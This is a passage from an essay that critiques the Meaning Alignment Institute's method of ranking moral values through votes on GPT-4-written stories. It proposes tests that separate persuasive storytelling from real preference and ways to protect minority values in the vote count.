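Participants in the trial could reject a story, but that isn't enough of a safeguard if almost any well-written story would persuade them. The Meaning Alignment Institute recognizes this danger when it discusses more powerful AI systems. It says the method needs moral reasoning that is hard to fake, so that an AI can't make any change of values "sound good". The same requirement should apply to GPT-4.

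Researchers could test it by writing two equally fluent stories for each pair of values. In one story, a person would feel wiser after moving from religious adherence to personal conscience, and in the other, a person would feel wiser after moving in the opposite direction. Each participant would read only one of the two, chosen at random.

Suppose 70 percent accept the story that ends with conscience, and 60 percent accept the one that ends with adherence. If neither the values nor the storytelling had any effect, one would expect about 50 percent both times. Good storytelling raises both figures, while a preference for one value raises one figure and lowers the other:

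- 50 + storytelling + values = 70
- 50 + storytelling − values = 60

Adding the two lines gives 15 points for storytelling, and subtracting them gives 5 points for the values. So participants think conscience is somewhat wiser, but three-quarters of the majority's margin above an even split comes from storytelling. If they had thought the two values equally wise, each story would have received 65 percent. Either story could then have produced an arrow, and the direction would have depended on which one GPT-4 happened to write.

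Persuasion wouldn't account for all 15 points, since a participant can sincerely think that each change is a gain for some people. To measure its effect, researchers could include a few polished stories about changes that hardly anyone should call a gain, such as a man's learning to keep only the promises that suit him. If those stories also received 60 percent, the other votes would mean very little.

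The test also depends on the stories being equally well written. If GPT-4 is better at writing about people who break free than about people who commit themselves, this will raise only one of the two figures, and the difference will look like a preference for conscience. Other readers should therefore rate how well written each story is before anyone votes on it, and people who hold the value should write some of the stories. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest that real stories from participants' conversations could one day replace the generated ones. The Christian woman had already told one, about how she grew into her faith.

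To reliably detect a 10-point gap on a single pair, researchers would need about 350 people for each direction, far more than the 15 or so votes an arrow could have received in the trial. But they could learn a lot by averaging over many pairs. A hundred pairs with 15 votes in each direction would take 3,000 votes, or 1,000 people reading three stories each. Researchers could then look separately at pairs that set conscience against tradition, or rights against care, using coders who don't know how anyone voted. If the preference for conscience disappeared once people had read both kinds of story, the arrows towards it would have come from GPT-4 rather than the participants.

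### How the votes are combined

The gender objection is weakest at the last step, when people vote. Women make up about half the voters, and the sexes differ so little in how they reason that most women and most men will usually vote the same way. The published results mostly compare political parties, but anyone with data on each voter's sex and votes could check whether some arrows appear only because of the men's votes.

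Cultural minorities are easier to outvote. A sample of 500 Americans will contain about five people from a religion that makes up 1 percent of the population. Even a group that makes up 5 percent of the sample hardly affects the result. If 80 percent of everyone else accepts a story and only 30 percent of the group does, 77.5 percent of the whole sample still accepts it, which is too little opposition for the researchers to leave out the arrow.

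The trial had a partial safeguard, perhaps by accident. The system gave each participant the three stories closest in theme to their own value, so religious participants were probably more likely than others to judge the stories about religious adherence. If they agreed that personal growth in faith was wiser, secular voters didn't impose that judgment on them. But people whose own cards were about personal growth may have judged the same stories, and they would obviously have favoured personal growth.

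Another safeguard is to count each group separately and draw an arrow only if most people in every group accept it. Some online platforms already rank comments by their support across opposing groups. The Meaning Alignment Institute considered this approach but decided it was unnecessary, because Republicans and Democrats who had started from different values often agreed that a third value was wiser than either. That agreement makes it less likely that the results simply reflect one party's morality. But Hindus and Orthodox Jews make up a much smaller share of any American sample than either party does, so their agreement would need a separate check, with enough of them in the sample to make it informative.

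An unusual value can also rank at the bottom without a single vote against it. If one participant cares about ritual purity and no other card resembles hers, GPT-4 may have nothing to compare it with and so write no story about it. Her card then has no arrows, and PageRank gives it the lowest possible score, the same as a value that everyone has considered and outgrown. The researchers could easily fix this by listing such cards as "not yet compared" and looking for people who understand them well enough to judge.
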